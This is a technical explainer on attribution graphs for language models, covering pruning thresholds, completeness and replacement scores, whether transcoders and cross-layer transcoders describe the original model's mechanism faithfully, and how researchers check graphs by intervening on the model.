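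The pruned graph is then a simple chain in which E adds 4 to F1 and F1 adds 6 to the output. It omits an opposing route that cancels nearly all of this effect, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the prompt strongly promotes this token. A rule that included the node crossing the threshold would keep F2 and show the cancellation. Real graphs have hundreds of nodes, so a single node at the boundary usually matters less, but inhibitors can still fall below any threshold while the features they oppose stay above it.

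To show what is lost in pruning, Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of a graph for one acronym prompt. When they calculate the completeness score of a pruned graph, they count the missing nodes as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

The early cuts reduce completeness only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, ten times as much. The table shows no natural stopping point at 0.8, since the loss per node is already rising between 0.9 and 0.8. In general, the researchers found that they could remove about nine-tenths of the nodes with a 20% reduction in completeness.

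Lindsey and colleagues instead add a removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values, so opposite signs can cancel. Suppose F2 and R2 share a layer and position. Removing F2 combines its −3 with R2's +1 to make an error of −2, and the replacement score becomes $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.60$. If F2 counted as a separate error, the score would be $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Pruning can also raise the score. If a feature contributes 3 and the error node at the same layer and position contributes −3, removing the feature leaves a combined error of 0.

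Researchers can also make graphs smaller by training sparser transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning by varying both the number of active features in the transcoder and the amount of pruning. For a given final size, the best graphs came from transcoders with about 5–10 times as many active features as the researchers wanted to keep. To end up with 20 features per token, for example, they would train a transcoder with 100 to 200 active features per token and then prune the graph. Pruning can take into account what matters for a particular output, whereas a sparsity penalty during training applies to all text.

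The scores apply to pruned graphs, not to the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues draw these diagrams from selected parts of pruned graphs and deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognizes a math problem. They chose not to measure how much of the output the diagrams account for, so a completeness score of 0.70 for a pruned graph can't be applied to a six-box diagram drawn from it.

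### Lower error without a higher score

A transcoder that is better by other measures doesn't always give a higher replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 transcoders, hoping this would make error nodes matter less. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell, but so did the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The replacement score may have dropped because KL divergence measures only the difference in final predictions. If an error in one layer adds 2 to a logit and an error in a later layer subtracts 2 from the same logit, the predictions are unaffected, but both errors count against the replacement score. Fine-tuning could therefore reward transcoders whose errors cancel, without making any single error smaller. The drop is small, and the researchers note that a different balance between their two training goals might have avoided it.

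Lindsey and colleagues also compared reconstruction error with replacement scores across many transcoders. Within each architecture, the two were closely related, and lower error usually meant a higher score. But transcoders with skip connections had lower scores than others with the same error, because the earlier errors that a skip connection passes on do not raise the score. On GPT-2, transcoders with skip connections usually did worse overall, except when they were very sparse.

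*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives a more recent example in which choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant choosing the worse graphs. It studies sparse autoencoders that describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. A nested version, which learns both turn-level and token-level features, had a slightly higher error on individual tokens than an ordinary autoencoder (0.167 compared with 0.162). But on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, its turn-level features had better graph scores than ordinary features combined over each turn afterward. The two sets of features differed in more than their error, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of error.

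### Other thresholds in use

Others have adopted the defaults of Ameisen and colleagues, with variations. Hanna and colleagues use 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges in an example. The library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists defaults of 0.8 and 0.98, with a cap of 7,500 feature nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps features until they account for 95% of influence, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700.

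A percentage threshold keeps fewer nodes when influence is more concentrated. If five nodes have shares of 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the top two reach 80%. If each has 20%, it takes four. *DifFRACT* reports this effect in an image-generating model, where it applies the 80% threshold to text and image features separately. A few image features carry most of the influence on the image side, so the threshold keeps a smaller fraction of image features than of text features. The number of features kept on each side is therefore a poor measure of how much that side contributes.

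A fixed cutoff, such as keeping every node with an influence above 0.01, has the opposite weakness. On a long prompt, a thousand features might each have an influence of 0.005. The cutoff would remove them all, although together they could matter as much as any single strong feature. A percentage threshold would keep many of them, but the graph would be unreadable.

The cap of 7,500 nodes limits computation, and its effect depends on the prompt and the transcoder. With 88 active features per token, as in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, it would cover every active feature on prompts of up to 85 tokens. With about 2,200 per token, as in the per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B-IT, it would cover only three tokens. On longer prompts, the software must choose which features to trace before it has the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly estimates influence,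 traces back from the most influential untraced nodes, and treats the remaining ones as errors. The software may therefore never compute the incoming edges of a feature that seems unimportant early on.

Scores with the same name can also refer to different parts of a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* explains that on Neuronpedia, the replacement and completeness scores of a subgraph count only the features that a user has grouped. A low subgraph score may mean that the user left out many features, even if the transcoder's errors are small.

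### Can influence lose track of the output?

Multiplying many non-negative matrices can make an attribution nearly independent of the output it is supposed to explain. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied methods that pass scores backward through image classifiers in this way, including some versions of LRP. They showed that the product approaches a matrix whose rows are all proportional to one another, so the highlighted pixels for "cat" look much like those for "dog".

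Influence is also a sum of products of non-negative numbers. For example, suppose each layer has two features with an activation of 1. Each feature receives 2 from its counterpart in the previous layer and −1 from the other feature there. After normalization, these inputs become two-thirds and one-third. One output receives 0.9 from the last layer's first feature and 0.1 from its second, and a rival output receives the reverse. The table lists the first feature in each layer, going back from the outputs.

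| Layers before the last | Influence on the output | Influence on its rival | Signed contribution to the output | Signed contribution to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 11.3 | −10.3 |

The signed contributions show that the feature increasingly favors one output over the other. But the influence scores approach 0.5 for both outputs, because taking absolute values turns each subtraction into an addition, and every further layer averages the two features.

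Short paths should prevent much of this. Paths in a CLT graph average 2.3 edges from embedding to output, so a typical path has only one or two steps after the edge into the output. In the example, one such step still leaves a clear difference, 0.63 against 0.37. A typical PLT path, with 3.7 edges, has two or three such steps, which remove most of the difference. Real graphs may also mix sources less than the example does. A chain of Copenhagen features that each draw mainly on the previous one can be long without blending different sources.

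This answer is inferred from path lengths on one prompt, not measured directly. It suggests that influence scores are most trustworthy for features near the output and least trustworthy for tokens and early features reached by long paths. Computing influence separately for two candidate outputs on the same prompt and comparing the rankings would test this directly. The usual average over outputs would hide any such problem because it merges the rows that need to be compared.

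### How stable the circuits are

For a fixed prompt, model and transcoder, the edge weights involve no random sampling, so repeating the calculation gives the same graph apart from rounding. The algorithm ranks nodes on the full graph, so every node kept at a node threshold of 0.7 is also kept at 0.8. Changing the threshold can still change the interpretation, as it does in the small example when F2 disappears.

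Circuits that describe a whole task are less stable, because their scores depend on which examples the researchers use. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) measured this by comparing edge scores across ten samples of the data, using circuits whose nodes are components of the original model, not transcoder features. The sign of an edge's score shows whether the edge helps or hurts performance on the task. Excluding edges whose average score was almost exactly zero, 9.1% of edges changed sign between samples for GPT-2 on identifying the recipient of an object, and 6.5% did for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. A reader who relied on one sample could therefore get the role of some edges backward. To avoid this, the paper resamples the data many times and discards the unstable edges before building the circuit.

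These percentages don't carry over to attribution graphs, which explain a single prompt. A comparable check would be to change the prompt slightly and see whether the same features appear. In a related test, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, only features that promoted "during" on some of them, and these became more specific as the transcoder grew. Two graphs for the same answer can therefore have different nodes even if the model is doing much the same thing. Grouping features into supernodes can make the graphs match, but the researcher has to decide which features belong together.

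The choice of transcoder also matters, because two transcoders trained on the same layer from different random starting weights can learn largely different features. No pruning threshold can correct for this, since pruning only selects from the features the transcoder learned. A finding is better supported if it appears in graphs from two separately trained transcoders, even when the individual features differ.

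## When the replacement reaches the right output by another mechanism

The training objective rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP's outputs with few active features, however it computes them. If it computes them differently from the MLP, every edge in a graph can be exact for the local replacement model and still misdescribe the original model. Two separately trained transcoders can agree and both be wrong about the original model, because the same objective can lead them to the same shortcut.

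### Small errors and different steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which reach the same sorted list by different steps. He traces it to the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, and any set of interpretable features that adds up to the activation is a valid description. A transcoder is meant to describe how an MLP computes its output, and it can be interpretable and accurate on ordinary text while describing a mechanism the MLP doesn't use.

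Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function, which would give large errors on unusual inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness requires more than agreement on unusual inputs. Lange, who studies the faithfulness of transcoders, describes two models that multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs never differ, but a description of one model's steps would be false of the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that tests of outputs can't distinguish mechanisms that always give the same outputs. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it.

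*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures the gap on a model whose MLP computation the researchers already knew. A transcoder's normalized error was only 1%, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465.

Olah points out that the replacement's steps can diverge only so far from the model's, because each transcoder has to reproduce the output of one MLP layer with a single layer of features. Similarly, two sorting programs would probably have to be the same if their memory had to match after every step. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen this limit, because features in early layers can supply the outputs of later layers.

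### A feature for one data point

Olah's toy model is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU units per coordinate compute this exactly:

$$y_i = \max(0,\, x_i) + \max(0,\, -x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly these units. Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with one repeated point $p$, which has a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned a further feature, which detects $p$ and writes $p$:

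$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \max(0,\, \lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder memorized $p$, which the original layer treats like any other input. The new feature makes the transcoder sparser because it can produce the whole output on $p$ alone, while the correct mechanism needs three active units, one per coordinate. The transcoder also rotated its ordinary units for those coordinates so that they stayed inactive on $p$. Features like this need both a repeated data point and a penalty on activity, and Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on the product of the two.

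Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the dot product is 3, the activation is 1, and the output is correct. The table compares the original layer with this feature alone when the first coordinate changes. In a trained transcoder, other features might become active and reduce the difference.

| First three coordinates of the input | Original layer | Data-point feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
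| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

An attribution graph for $p$ would contain no error. The first output coordinate would receive 1 from each of the three inputs and −2 from the bias, which add up to the correct value of 1. But in the original layer, the second and third inputs have no effect on that output.

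Both of Olah's conditions probably hold when researchers train transcoders on real text, which contains many copies of passages such as software licenses. But language models also memorize such passages, and when they do, a transcoder feature for the passage correctly reflects the model. Researchers can't tell from the feature's behavior alone whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

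### Matching slopes as well as outputs

On $p$, the original layer and the data-point feature have the same output but different Jacobians. For the first three coordinates they are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{T}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. Here the penalty is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would be extremely expensive, so he multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

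$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}} \rVert_F^2 = K\, \mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{T}}\, v \rVert^2$$

The constant $K$ depends on how $v$ is drawn. In the example, if each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $K$ is 1 and the average is again 6.

With this penalty, the transcoder no longer learned the data-point feature, but its units for the three coordinates were still slightly rotated. Olah warns of a loophole in which a transcoder learns features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. He also doubts that matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly is desirable in a real model. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian has one large component for the active concept and nine small ones that are side effects of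 sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched all ten components would reproduce the side effects. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and it tests the penalty only on the toy example.

### Slopes in trained language models

Jacobians also provide a test of faithfulness for very small changes in a real MLP's input. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, used it to compare transcoders with a new kind of replacement layer on the 18-layer research model. Instead of features that each write a fixed vector, the new layer has linear maps that switch on and off:

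$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, which determines how strongly each map $U_t V_t$ applies. With the same number of active units, these layers matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. Larger transcoders also appeared to match it less well than smaller ones, although they generally have smaller reconstruction errors. A researcher who picks the transcoder with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore pick a less faithful one.

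Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians at one layer of Gemma 3 4B to features that closely copy a single neuron. Together, those features reached about 0.3 without the others, while all the other features combined reached only about 0.05. The other features may still describe real concepts, but they match little of how the MLP responds to small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger changes.

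Addition is a harder case to judge. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task instead contain lookup features for particular pairs of last digits. To add last digits on a circle, a model could turn 36 degrees for each unit, so 6 + 9 would give 540 degrees, the same position as 5. A lookup table would need up to 100 features, one for each pair of digits.

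Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the lookup description accurate in some sense, but inefficient and missing key structure. Olah treats simplicity and faithfulness as separate concerns, because one mechanism can have both simple and complicated descriptions. If the lookup features respond to changes as the model does, the graph describes the right mechanism clumsily; otherwise it describes the wrong mechanism.

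### Two steps turned into one

Lange and colleagues make the main case against CLTs in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They built a small network by hand so that they would know its mechanism. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

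$$e = \max(0,\, a - b - 1), \quad f = \max(0,\, b - a - 1), \quad g = \max(0,\, c - d - 1), \quad h = \max(0,\, d - c - 1)$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \max(0,\, e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c were −1, g would be 0 and so would i. The second layer therefore can't compute its output without the results of the first.

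Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly with no active second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four activated on inputs for which one of the XORs was false. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real second layer does.

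In a graph made with this CLT, a path would run from the inputs to a lookup feature and on to i, with no path from e to i. Setting e to 0 after the first layer of the original network would change i from 1 to 0, but the CLT would still write 1 because its feature would already have read the inputs. The usual warning signs would be absent, since the edges would add up exactly, no error node would have any weight, and the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1.

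The two mechanisms can also give different answers on inputs outside the training set. A simple lookup feature for the input above is

$$\max(0,\, a - b + c - d - 3)$$

The lookup feature is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. Now let a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. The original network has e = 2 and i = 1, but this lookup feature is 0, and so are the similar features for the other three true cases. The original mechanism gives a strange answer here, since c equals d, but a faithful replacement would give the same answer.

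One objection is that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-layer description might be good enough. Lange answers that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original took two steps.

### Why the training objective favors shortcuts

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for a CLT feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector:

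$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, so before the tanh applies, the penalty for writing to four layers is only twice the penalty for writing to one. The tanh flattens the penalty further because it never exceeds 1. Transcoders with a Top-k function limit only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

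The next table compares one feature that writes to four layers with four features that each write to one layer. Every decoder vector has length 1, every activation is 1, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are 1.

| How the cost is calculated | One feature, four layers | Four features, one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| Joined length, without tanh | 2 | 4 |
| Joined length, with tanh | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| Number of active features | 1 | 4 |

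This discount helps merge work that several layers repeat. But it applies equally when a later layer does something new with an earlier result, if an early feature can predict what the later layer will write.

Shortcuts usually need more features in total. To check that ten pairs of inputs all differ, a network like the toy would need 21 neurons, two for each pair and one to combine them. A lookup table would need 1,024 features just for the true cases, because each pair can differ in two ways. For some computations, a lookup table may need too many features, and the toy's 16 inputs make one unusually easy to learn. But the penalty applies only to active features. On a true input, the lookup table has one active feature and the step-by-step version has 11, so the penalty may still favor memorizing common combinations in a CLT with millions of features.

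### Early layers and a software license

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, more of their active features should be in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The PLTs, which were also trained jointly across layers, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. So the imbalance probably comes from the cross-layer design rather than from GPT-2's activations.

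They then made graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts, including memorized passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet, and added up the positive edges by layer. With an existing CLT, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas with PLTs it built up roughly evenly over the model's full depth.

Both results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT would also tend to have more features in early layers, because it would represent a persistent concept once, where it first appears. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders trained by different groups and left out negative edges.

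The most detailed comparison concerns the MIT license, a standard text that accompanies much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 other prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. When the researchers set the second group to a moderately negative strength, the model predicted "selling" instead. A similar change had similar effects on a made-up license.

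The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identified single tokens or were active on almost everything. A reader of the CLT graph would conclude that the model had memorized the license, while a reader of the PLT graph would conclude that it was mostly applying general grammar, with some memorized corrections.

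The intervention is evidence that the verb-list features capture something the original model can use, so a CLT that omits them probably leaves out something real. It doesn't prove that the whole PLT account is right. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may recall this license in one step, in which case the CLT would be correct and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. Olah's transcoder covered a single layer, so PLTs can be unfaithful too.

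Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the share of its decoder's squared length that goes to later layers. Features with a larger share tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across the tested layers. They interpret this as a sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. It could also mean that some features combine neurons from several layers, as CLTs are meant to do, and so resemble no single neuron.

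### Merged repetition or a skipped step

Ameisen and colleagues calculate average path length by adding up the strengths of all paths from embeddings to outputs, separately for each number of edges. For example, if two-edge paths have 70% of the total strength and three-edge paths have the other 30%, the average is 2.3. The CLT's average on their capital-city prompt is also 2.3.

A CLT's paths can be shorter than a PLT's either because the CLT merged duplicate features or because it left out a step. In the toy XOR example, the correct path has three edges: from an input to a first-layer feature, from there to a second-layer feature, and from there to the output. The CLT's path has two because it skips the second layer's computation.

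Merging repeated features can be harmless. Suppose one layer writes 2 in a "Copenhagen" direction, and the next layer reads this and adds 1 in the same direction. A CLT can represent both layers with a single feature that writes 2 and then 1. Removing that feature lowers the total by 3, as does removing the first layer's 2 in the original model. The two differ only if someone intervenes between the layers. Removing the 2 there stops the original's second layer from adding its 1, but the CLT still adds it.

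Merging also makes tracing more reliable, because one missing feature in a long chain of PLT features can prevent a researcher from following the path back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues give their own example of what merging can hide. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then city and country features reinforcing each other across layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. They write that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

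Lange and colleagues suggest checking whether the earlier layer writes in largely the same direction as the later one. If it does, the later layer may only be amplifying a feature. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the later layer is turning one feature into another, and a faithful graph should show both. By this test, going from Copenhagen to Denmark would probably count as a separate step. A more direct test is to block the later layer from reading the earlier result in the original model, which stops the XOR network from producing the right answer.

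### Tests of the proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising fix was to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. Before the tanh, the penalty for writing to four layers would then be four times the penalty for writing to one. Hansen tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Adding the lengths also made the penalty harder to tune, because the lengths of the decoder vectors varied more.

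The experiment was informal, but the tanh may help explain the result. In the penalty example, the change raises the penalty on one feature that writes to four layers from 0.96 to just 1.00, still far below the 3.05 for four separate features. The change would have more effect on weakly active features, for which the tanh is nearly linear.

Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers, and a five-layer window would reduce this to about 400. Training would take much less compute, but features could still skip steps within the window. They had not tested this when they proposed it.

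There is more evidence for fixes within a single layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a training term that pulls each feature toward a combination of up to four neurons. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this made the transcoder's Jacobian more similar to the MLP's but increased unexplained variance by 0.018. Starting each encoder vector at a neuron's direction gave a similar improvement. Neither change addresses skipping between layers, which a single-layer transcoder can't do.

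The linear maps of Lindsey, Chen and colleagues have a different drawback. They have no fixed decoder vectors, so the usual edge formula doesn't apply. The researchers therefore use sparse autoencoder features as nodes and label each edge with the maps it passes through. They found these graphs somewhat more unwieldy than ordinary ones, and some of the maps were hard to interpret.

### Why the older methods avoid this problem

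Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work on the original network, so no replacement can introduce a different mechanism. On Olah's repeated point, gradient times input correctly attributes the first output coordinate's whole value of 1 to the first input. A graph built on the data-point feature attributes 1 to each of the three inputs and −2 to the bias. These scores also add up to 1, but they don't describe the original layer.

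In the XOR example, the original network and the simple lookup feature differ only in their intermediate steps. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, gradient times input gives each input a score of 1 in both, and the constants contribute −3. The scores are equally right for both networks because they don't describe the steps between input and output. LRP does pass relevance through intermediate units, which in the original network would include e and g.

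In a language model, the intermediate units would be neurons. Transcoder features are usually easier to name, but researchers have to check whether the original model uses them. Graphs with neurons as nodes don't need that check, but they still depend on frozen attention patterns and normalization.

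## Checking a graph by intervening on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Some of these predictions are almost certain to hold, so a successful intervention may be weaker evidence than it seems.

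### How an intervention works

The original model contains no transcoder features to switch off, so researchers change its MLP outputs instead. The software runs the model normally and records its MLP outputs and the activation of every feature. It then gives one feature a new activation, such as zero, multiplies the change in activation by the feature's decoder vector, and adds the result to the MLP output. If a feature has activation 3 and decoder vector $(2, 0)$, removing it subtracts $(6, 0)$ from the MLP output. The rest of the output stays the same, including the part the transcoder failed to reproduce. The original model then computes its later layers from the changed residual stream, and the transcoder's encoder computes the new activations of later features from that stream.

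A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. In the earlier Copenhagen example, a single CLT feature stood for one layer that writes 2 and a second layer that reads this and adds 1. If we subtract the 2, the second MLP no longer adds its 1, so subtracting the feature's 1 as well leaves −1 instead of 0.

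| | First layer writes | Second layer writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Subtracting at each layer as the model runs | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Constrained patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constrained patching avoids the double counting by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance, from the normal run, and fixing them over a chosen range of layers. In the example, it sets the second layer's output to $1 - 1 = 0$. After the last layer in the range, the original MLPs can respond to the change.

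MLPs inside the range can't respond to the intervention. Suppose a third layer contains a "Denmark" feature that depends on the Copenhagen direction and adds 4 to a logit. If the range ends at the second layer, the third MLP recomputes its output without the Copenhagen direction in its input, and the 4 may disappear. If the range includes the third layer, the software holds that layer's output at its recorded value, and the 4 remains. A range that covered every layer would fix all the MLP outputs, so the intervention couldn't check the graph.

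We can use the graph to choose where a range should end. In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and later, such as a group that promotes "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to stay level for ranges that ended before layer 13, and to shrink as the range extended further into the later layers.

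Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, so that each can respond to the change. In the example, it would remove the 4 because the recalculated Denmark feature would be inactive. But it uses the transcoder to calculate these responses, so inside the range it partly tests the replacement model against itself. Errors can also cascade as the software repeatedly encodes and decodes features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default. It also offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching, which prevents other features from responding at all.

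### Which predictions can fail

When they intervene, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns at their values from the normal run, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will match the graph. Suppose feature A has an edge of 6 into feature B, whose pre-activation is 10. Turning A off changes B through the same decoder vector, attention weights and encoder vector used to compute the edge weight. B's pre-activation therefore falls to about 4, whether or not the original model computes anything with A or B. Ameisen and colleagues say agreement is guaranteed when the patching range ends at B's own layer.

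The real test is whether removing A has the predicted knock-on effects. If B has an edge to feature C, and C promotes a token, then removing A, which lowers B's input, should also weaken C and lower the token's logit. This prediction depends on how the original MLP responds to the change in B's input, which the researcher hasn't fixed. The MLP may write less of what activates C, as the transcoder predicts, or it may respond differently.

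Even a confirmed knock-on effect doesn't show how many steps the model takes. In the XOR network, removing what the lookup feature writes to the first layer would also silence the second layer, as the graph predicts, even though the graph leaves out the second layer's computation.

Freezing attention during the intervention also hides the graph's main omission, the effects a feature has by changing where heads attend. In the earlier example of a feature that had only this kind of effect, removing the feature lowered the output from 9 to 5, but its frozen score was 0. With attention frozen, the intervention would leave the output at 9, and the graph would pass the check. Researchers have to let attention change to find the effects that the frozen graph missed.

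### Three case studies

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by reversing the sign of whole groups of features. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word weakened the later features that depended on that word's initial. A group that promotes "DA" became weaker when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected if it depends on both letters.

A more demanding test used the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", whose graph shows two parallel routes to "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball in particular. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a much smaller effect on the other route. This suggests that the routes are parallel, because a single chain running through both groups of features would have produced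 a large effect on the other route.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses two main routes to add 36 and 59. One works out the last digit, and the other the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features, which weakened the last-digit route in the earlier example, left the size route mostly intact. Suppressing the "about 30" or "about 59" features weakened the size route and left the last-digit route mostly intact.

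The wrong answers are harder to interpret. The model may have answered 98 because it added the remaining 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the "ends in 9" features are suppressed, because $6 + 6 = 12$.

| Suppressed features | Answer if the model doubles the other digit | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 92 | 91 |

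Ameisen and colleagues report the failure and warn readers not to put much weight on such numerology. The graph itself implies only that the model should lose the correct last digit but keep the approximate size, and both 98 and 91 fit this. The doubling explanation goes beyond the graph, and it was right in one of two attempts. A last digit picked at random from the nine wrong ones would match the explanation's prediction one time in nine, so the 98 is weak evidence for the explanation.

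Suppressing features later in the last-digit route made the model less certain. When the researchers suppressed the features that combine a 6 with a 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range. This also fits the graph, since the size route alone should narrow the answer only to a range.

### What the researchers could choose

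In these case studies, the researchers chose which features to group, which layers to patch and how strongly to change the features. They had a reason for each choice, but each also makes it easier for the interventions to succeed.

Similar features are grouped because, as in the "Digital" example, each may contribute only partly to one component of the mechanism. But testing a group supports only the simplified diagram and doesn't show whether the edges between individual features are right.

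Constrained patching requires choosing a range of layers. Ending the range too early misses some of what the features write, while ending it too late overwrites the model's responses. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that lowered the logit most. This is a sensible way to find the range that misses least, but picking the largest of many results also exaggerates the effect. If 16 possible ranges had independent random effects with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 1.8. The actual exaggeration is probably smaller, because neighboring ranges give similar results. It also applies mainly to the logit, since the researchers did not choose the range by its effect on intermediate features.

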